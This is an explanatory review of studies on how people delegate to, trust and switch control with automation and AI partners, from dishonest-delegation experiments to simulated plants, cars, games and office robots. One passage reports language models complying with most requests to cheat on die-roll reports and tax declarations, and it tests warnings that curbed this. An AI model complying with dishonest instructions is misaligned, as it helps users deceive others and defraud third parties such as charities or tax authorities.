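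Direct evidence about moral cost is missing. The researchers asked participants afterwards how guilty and responsible they felt, among other questions, but report no clear interpretation of the answers. This is not strong evidence against the explanation, because people who would have felt very guilty may have avoided cheating. The case for moral cost therefore rests on comparing the four conditions, which differed in more than how vague the instruction was. Writing rules takes six decisions, while choosing training data takes one. The dial was also the only method with a verbal description of the dishonest option, and the wording made that option sound respectable.

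### Showing people what the dial does

Engelmann and colleagues gave every participant the slider and varied, one at a time, the labels on its ends and whether participants could see what each setting would do.

Half of the participants got a preview table with ten example rolls. As they moved the slider, the table showed what the program would report for each roll and the total of those reports. The preview made no significant difference to how honest people were, although it should have made them more honest if people cheat with a dial because they don't know what the machine will do. The average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, and behavior at both ends of the slider was also similar. Participants did use the preview, looking at 7.5 settings on average before choosing one, compared with 2.8 without it.

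This result rules out the simplest version of the moral-cost explanation, in which people protect their conscience by staying ignorant. But people may be uncomfortable with spelling out a lie rather than with knowing about it. Someone with the preview knows that the program will turn a 1 into a 6, but does not have to write the 6. The large gap between the rules and the dial fits this idea.

Köbis and colleagues also asked a separate group what they expected the machine to do after training on each of the three data sets, and the most common expectation was right for all three. The people who chose dishonest training data didn't have to spell out a lie, but they probably knew roughly what they would get. Participants in a supplementary study didn't have to spell out a lie either. They picked an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred agents with a dishonest record. They were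 also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Changing the labels

The labels had a much larger effect than the preview. When Engelmann and colleagues relabeled the dial's ends "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56.

| Setting | "Accuracy" and "profit" | "Honesty" and "cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | 11% | 30% |
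| Exact middle | 20% | 20% |
| Maximum over-reporting | 31% | 20% |

Köbis and colleagues had already tried different labels, replacing "maximize accuracy" with "not prioritize profit at all" and "maximize profit" with "fully prioritize profit". Their results held, so the original findings did not depend on the word "accuracy", which some people might have thought compatible with a good profit. But neither pair of labels refers to lying, so the check could not measure how many people realised they were asking for lies.

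The word "cheating" may make people feel worse about a choice they already knew was dishonest, or it may tell them that the choice is dishonest. Engelmann and colleagues fairly ask what could seem wrong with maximising profit in a paid online experiment. The experimenters had built the machine and put "maximize profit" on its dial, so a participant could reasonably think that setting was permitted. The analysis counts anyone who chose it believing this as a full cheat, although they were not lying in the usual sense. A third possibility is that participants saw the word "cheating" and guessed which end of the dial the experimenters wanted them to choose.

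The labels cannot explain the whole effect. With "honesty" and "cheating" on the slider, 30% of people chose the honest end, compared with about 75% who wrote honest rules in the earlier studies. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the samples differed and only one of the slider's seven settings counted as honest. A fairer comparison would warn slider users and rule writers equally plainly that over-reporting is cheating, then compare the average number of false pips they asked for.

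### Requests in plain language

People now instruct many AI systems in ordinary sentences, and Köbis and colleagues tested this in Study 3. Each of their 390 participants reported their own rolls and wrote one instruction for another person and one for a chatbot. They then said what they had intended each agent to report for ten rolls, and the researchers used these answers to class each instruction as honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest.

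By this measure, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same rate as for the rules and much lower than for the training data or the dial. Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, so the participants may have judged themselves leniently, but even 40% is less than half the rate on the dial.

The result doesn't fit well with the idea that vagueness encourages cheating. A written instruction can be as vague as a dial setting, and Köbis and colleagues initially grouped plain language with the methods that should make cheating easier. One of their example instructions is to do whatever is ethically correct, but to consider the writer's financial interest if undecided. Most people who could have written such an instruction asked for honest reports instead.

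One likely difference is that the dial offers "maximize profit" as a ready-made option, while people facing an empty text box have to think of the request and word it themselves. The preparation also differed, because participants in Study 3 watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting before they wrote anything. The comparison may have made it obvious which reports were lies, much as the word "cheating" did on the slider. Instructions were also less likely to be classified as dishonest by accident, because people who meant nothing in particular by them could still say afterwards that they had wanted accurate reports.

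In Study 3, unlike with the dial, people could send the same kind of instruction to a person or a machine. The amount of cheating they requested did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12).

Study 4 found a small difference between machine and human agents in a different task. Its 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross as a "tax". On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. This gap is far smaller than the differences between the dial, the training data and the rules, though Köbis and colleagues note that it could matter across a whole country's tax returns. People asked for more lies mainly when the controls made asking easy, and only slightly more, if at all, because the agent was a machine.

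Delegating to a machine can also make people behave better. In the 2022 study of the collective risk dilemma, a game in which group members give up money to avoid a shared loss, participants acted more generously when artificial agents played for them. Perhaps committing to a plan in advance makes people think more about the group. Whatever the reason, Köbis and colleagues' results apply best to tasks like theirs, in which one person can gain by misreporting and no one else is obviously watching.

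### Whether the agent goes along with it

Unlike the program behind the dial, a person or a language model can refuse an instruction. Köbis and colleagues therefore gave the written instructions from Study 3 to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents could earn 5 cents for every report that matched what the writer had wanted, so they had a financial reason to obey.

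Human agents and GPT-4 both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions requested full cheating, such as "please cheat for the maximum", people complied with 42% of requests and GPT-4 with 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Half of the human agents reported the rolls honestly instead, even though it cost them money.

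People might have phrased their requests to a machine more bluntly, which would make the comparison unfair. To check this, the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, without telling the agents which kind the writer had in mind, and the difference remained.

They then tested three other models on the requests written for machines. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the full-cheating requests, the same rate as GPT-4 in this round, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. In the tax task, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. Scientific American quotes one participant's instruction from this task: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models were more cautious here because tax evasion is a familiar wrong, unlike misreporting a die roll for a few cents.

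The researchers also tested three warnings, or guardrails: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls. They placed each one either in the model's background instructions, which a company would normally write, or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three models mostly stopped only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's message.

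A sentence forbidding a specific kind of cheating is not a very practical safeguard. A user who wants to cheat will not add one, and a company that adds one automatically has to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid. General warnings would be much easier to use, but they worked less well.

The human agents might have behaved differently with more at stake. They were working for small sums on a research website, and an employee who risks losing a job might obey more often, or might refuse more often if the lie could lead to prosecution. The model results will also become outdated, because all four models date from 2023 or 2024 and developers keep changing how their models respond to harmful requests. Newer models do not necessarily refuse more. GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to talk out of cheating, and Köbis and colleagues suspect that developers had put more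 emphasis on pleasing users when training the later ones.

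## Switching between manual and automatic control in a simulated plant

In a series of experiments from the early 1990s, operators of a simulated factory could hand over control and take it back as often as they liked, whereas people in Köbis and colleagues' second study decided only once whether to hand a task to a machine. Each part of the plant ran either by hand or automatically, so operators had a switch instead of a dial. The experiments produced an influential account of when people hand over control. Operators used automation more when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, but they were slow to change, and some favoured one mode almost regardless of how they rated that trust.

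### The plant and its faults

The simulated plant was a pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid such as milk to kill bacteria. John Lee ran the experiments at the University of Illinois, where Neville Moray chaired his doctoral committee. The two published papers on the work in 1992 and 1994. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant.

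The plant had three automatic controllers. Operators could use each controller or do its job themselves by typing commands, so the plant could be partly manual and partly automatic. Faults occurred from time to time, and some soon cleared while others continued.

After each trial, operators rated their trust by answering questions such as "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). This description of the scale comes from *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 literature review for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Operators also rated their self-confidence in running the plant by hand, so Lee could compare both ratings with how much each person used the automatic controllers.

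In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a later review of the field, a fault usually reduces trust most immediately and has a diminishing effect over the following trials. Trust gradually recovers after a transient fault, but if the fault continues, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it.

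Trust does not always recover fully, even when the automation becomes reliable again. Lee and See suggest that this is because operators can't watch a pump controller at work unless they are using it. An operator who has switched to manual control sees no evidence that the controller has improved. This may also explain why trust doesn't recover quickly even if, as the EUROCONTROL review claims, only the one or two most recent experiences affect it. For an operator who has switched to manual control, the most recent experience of the automation is still the fault.

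### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee's second experiment linked the ratings to what operators did. He used a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from the values before it. A simplified version is:

automatic use now = m × previous automatic use + g × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + unexplained variation

Automatic use is the percentage of a trial that an operator spends in automatic mode. The inertia m, between 0 and 1, is how strongly operators carry on as before, and g is how much their automatic use shifts for each point by which trust exceeds self-confidence. The individual bias is a constant for each operator, higher for those who tend to favour automation.

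The table gives an example with invented numbers. Inertia is 0.6 and g is 4. Two operators give identical ratings, but the first has a bias of 20 and the second 28. Before the fault, the first operator's use is steady at 80%, because 0.6 × 80 + 4 × (8 − 5) + 20 = 80.

| Trial | Trust | Self-confidence | Automatic use with bias 20 | Automatic use with bias 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8 | 5 | 80% | 100% |
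| First with the fault | 4 | 5 | 64% | 84% |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 54% | 74% |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 49% | 69% |
| Eventually | 4 | 5 | 40% | 60% |

Trust halves immediately, but use of the automation takes several trials to follow. The second operator also ends up using automation 60% of the time despite trusting it less than manual control. A researcher who saw only the usage figure might conclude that this person trusted the controllers.

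In Lee's data, the full model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. These figures are high, but they include the contributions of inertia and bias. If operators rarely switched modes, a model that just repeated their previous behaviour would also fit fairly well. To learn how much the ratings add, we would need to know how well the model fits without them.

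Other results are better evidence that the ratings matter. Lee's third experiment found the same pattern under different faults, and people's individual biases matched their general attitudes to automation. Lee and See also cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers in the familiar city had more confidence in their own route-finding, so they had a better alternative to the aid. They were probably also better at spotting its errors, so self-confidence may not explain the whole difference.

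Operators gave their ratings at the end of each trial, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. Trust can lead to use, but an operator who has just run the plant automatically without trouble also has good reason to report more trust. People's self-confidence can be misplaced too. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the researchers based the automation on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

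According to the EUROCONTROL review, faults in the system lower trust, while accidents that happen to the operator lower self-confidence.

### Carrying on by hand until the plant failed

On this model, an operator who is struggling with manual control should lose self-confidence and turn the automation on. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what operators did before severe accidents and found that very few switched to automatic control. Most carried on by hand when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible.

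Turning the automation on took the same number of keystrokes as giving a manual command, so typing effort does not explain the result. Lee and Moray conclude that operators were biased towards staying with manual control. This recalls the robot-arm study in which Kim and colleagues inferred that people forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's.

This bias may have causes other than preference. An operator in the middle of an emergency may be too busy to think about switching, or may doubt that the controller can cope with a plant that is already out of control. Equal keystrokes don't rule out either explanation. But the finding does show that manual control is not always a sign of confidence, since some of these operators were plainly doing badly.

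Other studies have found that people are slow to return to automation. The EUROCONTROL review describes an experiment by Riley in which people took longer to turn automation back on after a failure when the risks were high. Lee and See explain more generally how two people who start with nearly the same opinion of automation can end up at opposite extremes. Someone with slightly more trust switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone with slightly less stays with manual control and never gets that evidence.

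### Trust in one pump and not another

Lee and Moray built on earlier work by Muir, who had studied trust in the same kind of plant. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on how well the plant ran.

Lee and See report from this and related work that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that was always the same. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much, but has to keep watching one that sometimes delivers 2% too much or too little. Lee's fourth experiment is consistent with this, since operators checked controllers more often when they did not trust them.

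Muir and Moray also asked how far distrust spreads. Operators separately rated their trust in a pump's ability to respond accurately, in its display, and in the pump overall. When the display was poor, they trusted the same pump's control system less, even though the control system was working properly. But the distrust did not spread to similar pumps that worked independently. This supports giving each controller its own switch. With a single dial for the whole plant, an operator who distrusted one pump would have to reduce automatic control of the others too, and the researcher would mistake this for a general loss of trust.

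There is more doubt about Muir and Moray's finding that trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report that their own earlier attempt to replicate this failed, and that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Their participants, who were undergraduates, used automatic control more than manual, whereas Muir and Moray's operators did the opposite. The preference for manual control in the early experiments may therefore have depended partly on who the operators were and how they were trained.

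It may also matter who receives the control. Lee and See describe a version of the plant by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which people could hand a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to delegation when people thought they were handing over to a machine. When they thought they were handing over to a person, they delegated more if they believed they themselves seemed untrustworthy. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators see themselves as ultimately responsible for what automation does, but as sharing responsibility with a human partner.

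### What the switch leaves out

A switch has only two positions, so it can miss gradual changes in trust. Suppose an operator's trust in a controller falls from 9 to 7 while self-confidence stays at 6. Trust is still higher than self-confidence, so the operator may well leave the controller on. The log then shows no change, although one more fault might be enough to make the operator take over. A dial could record the drop as a small turn towards manual control.

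That assumes people would use the positions in between. Air traffic controllers might not, since the EUROCONTROL review reports anecdotal evidence that they use a tool once their confidence in it passes a certain level and otherwise don't use it at all. For someone who thinks like this, a dial would give the same two readings as a switch. Lee and See note that reliance on automation is often more graded, because real systems combine many modes, but they treat it as on or off to simplify their discussion.

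A switch shows more clearly than a dial when someone took control. If an operator switches to manual eight seconds after a fault begins, the researcher can compare that delay with other people's. An operator with a dial might lower it gradually from 0.8 to 0.4 over half a minute, and the researcher would have to decide which point counts as taking over. The switch's record also shows whether the person or the machine was in charge at the time of an accident, whereas a dial at 0.5 means they shared control.

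Neither record shows why someone chose a setting. Choosing manual control can be sensible even when trust is high. The EUROCONTROL review notes that people, alone or working with automation, have sometimes outperformed automated systems that were mathematically optimal in theory.

### When the robot can also switch

An operator who never switches modes may be content with the current one or too busy to change it. One remedy is to let the machine switch modes as well. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, compared this arrangement with one where only the operator could switch. In a simulated disaster site, 20 people sent a wheeled robot to find a victim and brought it back.

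In one mode, the operator drove the robot with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicked a point on the map and the robot found its own way there. Ten people did all the switching themselves by pressing a button. For the other ten, either the operator or the robot could switch at any moment, which Chiou and colleagues call mixed-initiative control. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen announced each change.

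The robot decided when to switch modes by comparing its actual movement with the movement an ideal route planner would predict. A large gap meant that the current mode was working badly. The researchers had used data from earlier experiments to set the rule, so that the robot would switch in situations where human operators had switched to improve performance.

Each of the five trials had two difficult 30-second periods. In one, the researchers added noise to the robot's distance sensor, which made automatic navigation worse. In the other, operators had to say whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical, which distracted them from driving. Each mode was therefore the better choice at some point, so someone who stayed in one mode throughout would perform worse than someone who switched at the right times.

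After every trial, operators rated their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves and how well they and the robot understood each other. They trusted the robot under both arrangements. With mixed-initiative control, trust and understanding also rose as operators gained experience. Chiou and colleagues take this as evidence that people can come to trust a robot that takes control on its own initiative.

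However, the two groups may have been rating different things. One statement read "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time". This was mainly about navigation for operators who did all the switching, but for the others it also covered the robot's decisions to take or hand over control. Both groups were also getting better at the task, so a rise in trust could partly reflect smoother trials. With ten people in each group, differences between the two arrangements are uncertain.

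Under mixed-initiative control, if the robot turns its own autonomy on and the operator leaves it on, the operator may agree with the decision or may just not have reversed it yet. The operator's own switches are the most informative events in the log, especially those that undo something the robot has just done. Researchers therefore need to record who made each change as well as the mode.

Chiou and colleagues also summarise an earlier robot-navigation experiment by Desai and colleagues (not the students who built the virtual arm). Operators could switch between full autonomy and driving with the robot's assistance. They took longer to return to autonomy after reliability improved than they had taken to leave it. Similarly, trust in the pasteurisation plant fell faster than it recovered.

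### Fitting the automation to the person

Researchers call automation adaptable when the person can change how much it does, and adaptive when the system makes the change itself. The individual biases Lee found are a problem for adaptive automation, because a system that turned itself on whenever trust exceeded self-confidence would suit some operators and annoy others who had given the same ratings. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, likewise conclude that large individual differences make it hard to predict who will use automation.

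One way round this is to look for a trait that predicts the bias. Chiou and colleagues tried locus of control, the degree to which people believe that events in their lives depend on their own actions. They cite an experiment by Takayama and colleagues in which people who strongly held this belief took longer to steer a remote robot around an obstacle course. Assistance seemed to make those with the strongest belief perform worse, though the effect was not statistically significant. In another study by Acharya and colleagues, people with high locus of control scores gave the robot the most commands and often came into conflict with it.

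Both of those robots blended their commands with the operator's. With Chiou and colleagues' switch, operators with average and high scores seemed comfortable letting the robot take over. Perhaps people who like to be in charge mind a robot interfering with their steering more than giving it the whole job, especially when they can take the job back. This is only a guess, since the studies used different tasks and questionnaires.

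A system could also learn each operator's bias from when that person switches, rather than from a questionnaire. Chiou and colleagues' robot learned from earlier operators as a group and applied the same rule to everyone. Adjusting the rule for each person would take more data, and the system would have to distinguish inertia from preference. Otherwise, if an operator stayed in manual control through a crisis, as many did in the pasteurisation plant, the system might offer less help in the next one.

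### Sharing or trading the steering wheel

Carmakers also have to choose between traded control, in which the driver and the car take turns steering, and haptic shared control, in which the car pushes on the wheel while the driver steers. The main argument for shared control is that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and can feel how the car is steering, so they notice mistakes sooner. Critics of traded control worry that drivers will become complacent and stop paying attention because the car usually steers well, and then have to take over suddenly. Supporters of traded control argue that it makes clear who is steering and gives the driver a real rest. With shared control, drivers may end up fighting the wheel, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whose steering caused an accident.

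*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system should respond to people's reasons and that some person should be responsible for what it does.

The 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a country road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, overtaking slower traffic. Each drove once with no help and then eight times with automation, four times in each mode. At some point on every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

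With traded control, the car stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small force, and began to resume steering once the driver had eased off for more than a second. A driver could therefore switch between manual and automatic steering without pressing a button or deciding to switch.

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". They rated sufficient control, safety and trust higher with shared control. Several described having to readjust after abrupt takeovers. George and colleagues had made no predictions about these differences and treat them as exploratory.

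Four of the eight predicted differences in behaviour appeared. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the car's mistake, used less peak force, took over more often and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist.

Takeover counts and reaction times are harder to compare than they look because both were measured differently in the two modes. With shared control, the researchers counted a takeover each time the driver began to push against the car. With traded control, they counted one each time the driver's force switched the automation off. Drivers therefore had more chances to register a takeover with shared control, since the car kept pushing, than with traded control, where they couldn't register another until the automation came back on. The safety margin is a fairer comparison, but the difference there was small (p = 0.03) and would not be significant after a strict correction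 for eight tests.

The experiment also provides little evidence about complacency, the main worry about traded control. Participants knew that the automation could make dangerous mistakes, and it made one on every drive, each of which lasted less than two minutes. Complacency is more likely to develop over months in which nothing goes wrong. The traded version had no warning sounds or requests to take over, and a design with them might have felt less abrupt.

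Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. The researchers considered complacency as an explanation but thought the comparison between modes was evidence against it, since shared control had both faster reactions and higher ratings. However, their statistical model had already adjusted for mode, so complacency could still explain why slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control within the same mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which drivers notice more.

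George and colleagues also measured how hard the driver and the car pushed against each other, much as Collier and colleagues measured the angle between a person's command and the robot arm's movement. The harder they pushed, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. The car followed a recorded path regardless of what the driver intended, so this feeling depended only on how well the path happened to suit the driver.

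Conflict did not reliably reduce the feeling of control, and in an exploratory analysis of the shared-control drives, more conflict went with higher ratings for sufficient control. A driver who pushes against the wheel and sees the car respond has good evidence of being in charge. If this result holds up in a larger study, a system that treated every disagreement as a loss of control would sometimes be wrong, because the driver would feel more in control.

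## Choosing how an AI partner behaves in games

*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) gave people a say in how an AI partner behaved in a cooking game. Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant could choose whether they or the automatic controller ran a pump, but not how the controller ran it. The cooking game's control had three settings, Discourage, Neutral and Encourage, for each of two behaviours.

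The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs, one human and one AI, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and carry it to a delivery area. Both earn one point for every soup either of them delivers.

### How a setting changes the AI partner

The AI partner acts on a policy, a rule for choosing its next action that it learns by trial and error. Ordinary training rewards the policy only for delivered soups, so it learns one way of playing. McDonald and Gonzalez added a separate reward for each of three actions:

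reward = shared points + w₁ × own deliveries + w₂ × own onions in the pot + w₃ × own platings

At the start of each training game, the computer drew the three weights at random, some positive and some negative, and gave them to the policy as input. Over 500 million training steps, the policy learned to play differently at different weights. A player can therefore change its behaviour without retraining it, by setting each weight to −1 (Discourage), 0 (Neutral) or +1 (Encourage).

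In the main experiment, a single control set the AI's rewards for both plating and delivering. At Encourage, an AI that plated and delivered a soup earned 3 points, one shared and one for each action. At Neutral, it earned 1. At Discourage, it lost a point (1 − 1 − 1) but gained one if the human did both jobs, so it had good reason to leave them to the human. These settings changed the AI's goals, as the dial between accuracy and profit did, while the human kept full control of their own chef.

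McDonald and Gonzalez first ran a test with 59 people to check that this training hadn't produced a poor partner. They set every weight to zero and hid the controls. In four of the five kitchens, people scored higher with this partner than with a conventionally trained one, and usually preferred it.

### Seeing the settings and choosing them

Another 116 people then played three kinds of rounds with the new partner. In one kind, they chose the partner's settings before play began. In another, the computer picked the settings at random, and players could see but not change them. In the third, the settings were random and hidden. Everyone played three rounds of each kind in each of two kitchens and rated the partner on a 21-point scale after every round.

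| Rating of the partner | Visible settings compared with hidden | Chosen settings compared with hidden | Chosen settings compared with visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.8 | +2.1 | No difference |
| Effective | No significant difference | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| Enjoyable | No significant difference | +1.4 | +0.8 |

Seeing the settings was enough to make the partner feel predictable, but people found it clearly more effective and enjoyable only when they had chosen the settings themselves. Better results do not explain these differences, because the comparisons are between rounds with equal scores. Compared with hidden settings, choosing the settings raised enjoyment by slightly more than the increase associated with delivering one more soup.

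People who choose a setting also get the one they want, so they may be enjoying the setting rather than the act of choosing. Someone who likes serving soup could easily have been given a random partner that served it all. The analysis adjusts for the average effect of each combination of settings on ratings, but not for personal taste.

People also rated the partner higher when they thought it had followed its settings, and this link was about 30% stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. An AI that ignores an instruction may therefore annoy the person who wrote the instruction more than someone who only read it. The evidence is moderate, because a player who was irritated for another reason might have marked the partner down on every question.

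### The settings people chose

After nine rounds in a kitchen, participants chose a partner for the tenth. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that most choices in every kitchen were for the partner with adjustable settings.

In three kitchens, people then favoured encouraging one behaviour and discouraging the other, although other combinations scored as well or better. In a fourth, where the AI had to do all the cooking and serving, the vast majority sensibly encouraged both behaviours. In the fifth, they were split between two combinations, neither of which scored best.

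McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people gave up points for a partner they could predict. A partner that fills pots and leaves the serving alone is easy to predict, but it also gives each chef a job, and participants may have expected that division of work to score best. They had tried at most three of the nine possible combinations in that kitchen, so they could not have known which one earned the most points.

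### Choosing a role at every turn in chess

The cooking settings stayed the same for a whole round. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) let people change the division of work every turn. They used hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) chooses a move with it. On each turn, the participant chose a role and the AI took the other.

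This was a two-way switch, and each position gave the participant only partial control. In one position, the participant could name the knight but not decide where it went. In the other, the participant had to move the knight and could not use the queen instead.

The participants were eight members of a chess club, with ratings from 400 (a novice) to 2200 (an advanced club player). Their AI partner, Maia, imitates human play, including mistakes. It was rated 1500, but participants didn't know how strong it was. After practising on four positions, each played one full game against a computer opponent near their own level. They won five games and drew three.

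The paper reports more than 400 "mode-switching decisions", a count that includes choices to keep the same role. Nargund and colleagues dropped 36 turns, such as those in positions already won or lost, and analysed the other 381. Participants chose the hand 192 times and the brain 189 times. They changed roles on 133 of these turns (35%).

Before participants changed roles, their eyes moved more widely and less predictably over the board. The position also tended to be slightly closer to a turning point, scoring 0.052 on a fragility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.044 when they kept the same role. Their surprise, as measured by facial-analysis software, did not differ significantly (p = 0.055). Moves after a role change were a little worse, with an average loss of 0.43 pawns instead of 0.33.

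These comparisons treat the 381 choices as independent, but they came from only eight people, whose games lasted from 19 to 115 moves, so a few players' habits could produce much of the pattern. The worse moves also do not show that changing roles does harm, because a difficult position can prompt both a change and a mistake.

### Predicting a switch

Nargund and colleagues also trained a model to predict, second by second, whether a player was about to change roles. They left out one player whose eye-tracking data were unreliable. The model's best F1 score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted switches that happened with the share of actual switches that the model predicted.

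Only 128 of the remaining 361 choices were switches, so a program that always predicted a switch would have an F1 score of about 0.52. The version with the best F1 score was right 60.5% of the time, and a version that also used the chess position was right 64.7% of the time. A program that never predicted a switch would be right about 64.5% of the time. This comparison is rough because the researchers scored the model on seconds of thinking time, but the model clearly had little advantage. The training and test data also came from the same seven games, so the result doesn't show that the model would work for a new player.

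The interviews are more informative about why people switched. Most participants said they chose the hand when they faced many possible moves or did not know what to do, because the AI's choice of piece narrowed the options. Several chose the brain when a valuable piece was in danger or they feared a blunder. Two said they kept more control after the AI had played badly. Others had a standing rule, such as playing the hand unless they already had a move in mind.

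These reasons go beyond the balance of trust and self-confidence that Lee used to model the plant operators. A player can trust the AI moderately throughout a game and still switch repeatedly because they need different kinds of help in different positions.

Before the game, seven of the eight participants said they would rather be the brain when paired with a partner of similar strength, but only three participants' choices during the game matched their stated preferences. Nargund and colleagues suggest that choosing a role every turn was tiring, and that people made too little use of their freedom to switch. However, participants changed roles on a third of turns, which does not seem too seldom, though nobody knows how often a good player should change.

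### An AI that sets its own level

The AI can make this decision instead of the person. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 people in a computer game set in an office. Each person sorted deliveries with a robot on the other side of a counter. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch the documents' labels, so they had to cooperate. Filing a folder or shelving a book earned five points, and a piece of rubbish earned one.

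Ten people worked with each version of the robot for three eight-minute trials. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy. The fifth changed its level according to rules the researchers wrote after a pilot study. For example, if it was confident about which label the person needed, it brought the label; otherwise it asked. Participants could give orders to every version. The table shows how each version responded to a delivery at the door, and its average score and rating (out of 5).

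| Robot's autonomy | When the doorbell rings | Team score | Helpful | Capable | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carries on with its task | 206 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Low | Asks what to do | 197 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | Suggests answering it and waits | 203 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| High | Answers it and tells the person | 211 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | Answers it or asks the person to | 220 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

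Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score was significant. On average, teams with the adaptive robot beat teams with the high-autonomy robot by about two books' worth of points, while scores within each group typically varied by more than 30 points. Teams with either of these robots did accept significantly more deliveries than the other teams.

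The evidence on satisfaction is also mixed. People rated the adaptive robot highest for intelligence, although only its lead over the robot with no autonomy was significant. They rated the moderate robot slightly higher than the adaptive one for being helpful and capable.

The robot's questions seem to have been much of the problem at low autonomy. It asked 2,181 questions in 30 trials, or roughly one every seven seconds, and people responded to only 27% of them. Some participants said they were too absorbed in their own work to notice them. With the moderate robot, people accepted 66% of its suggestions but wished it would answer the door or sort the books without asking.

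People accepted only 42% of the adaptive robot's suggestions, but it was not necessarily worse at making them. It acted without asking when it was confident, so it asked only about the doubtful cases. Participants most disliked a robot telling them to change their own plans. They were more forgiving of wrong labels, and usually worked around the mistake by giving a new order or preparing a document that matched.

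### Who holds the setting

The cooking study compared settings users chose with random ones. The office study compared levels the designers fixed with levels the AI chose. Neither study shows whether a user, a designer or an AI would choose best for the same task. The main evidence for letting users choose is that they enjoy it, while the evidence for letting the AI choose is a higher score that may be due to chance.

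Designers also have more influence than these comparisons suggest. They wrote the rules by which the office robot changed its level and decided which two behaviours the cooking partner's controls would cover. A player who wanted the partner to keep out of the way had no setting for that. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that designers can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

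An AI can also adjust the setting itself while letting the user overrule it. The University of Washington's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype that adds explanations and requests for approval when a task looks risky or the user is a beginner, and the user can reverse these changes. This would spare people most of the decisions the chess players faced, but a busy user may not reverse a bad change.

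### From games to work

Players in these experiments agreed on the score, could see the result within minutes and lost little if the AI made a mistake. At work, people may disagree about what counts as a good result, and a deleted file may go unnoticed for a week. Salikutluk and colleagues acknowledge that missing the doorbell was the only major error possible in their game. They cite interviews by Hauptman and colleagues about responding to cyberattacks, in which people wanted to give AI more autonomy when the risk was low and keep more control themselves when the stakes were high.

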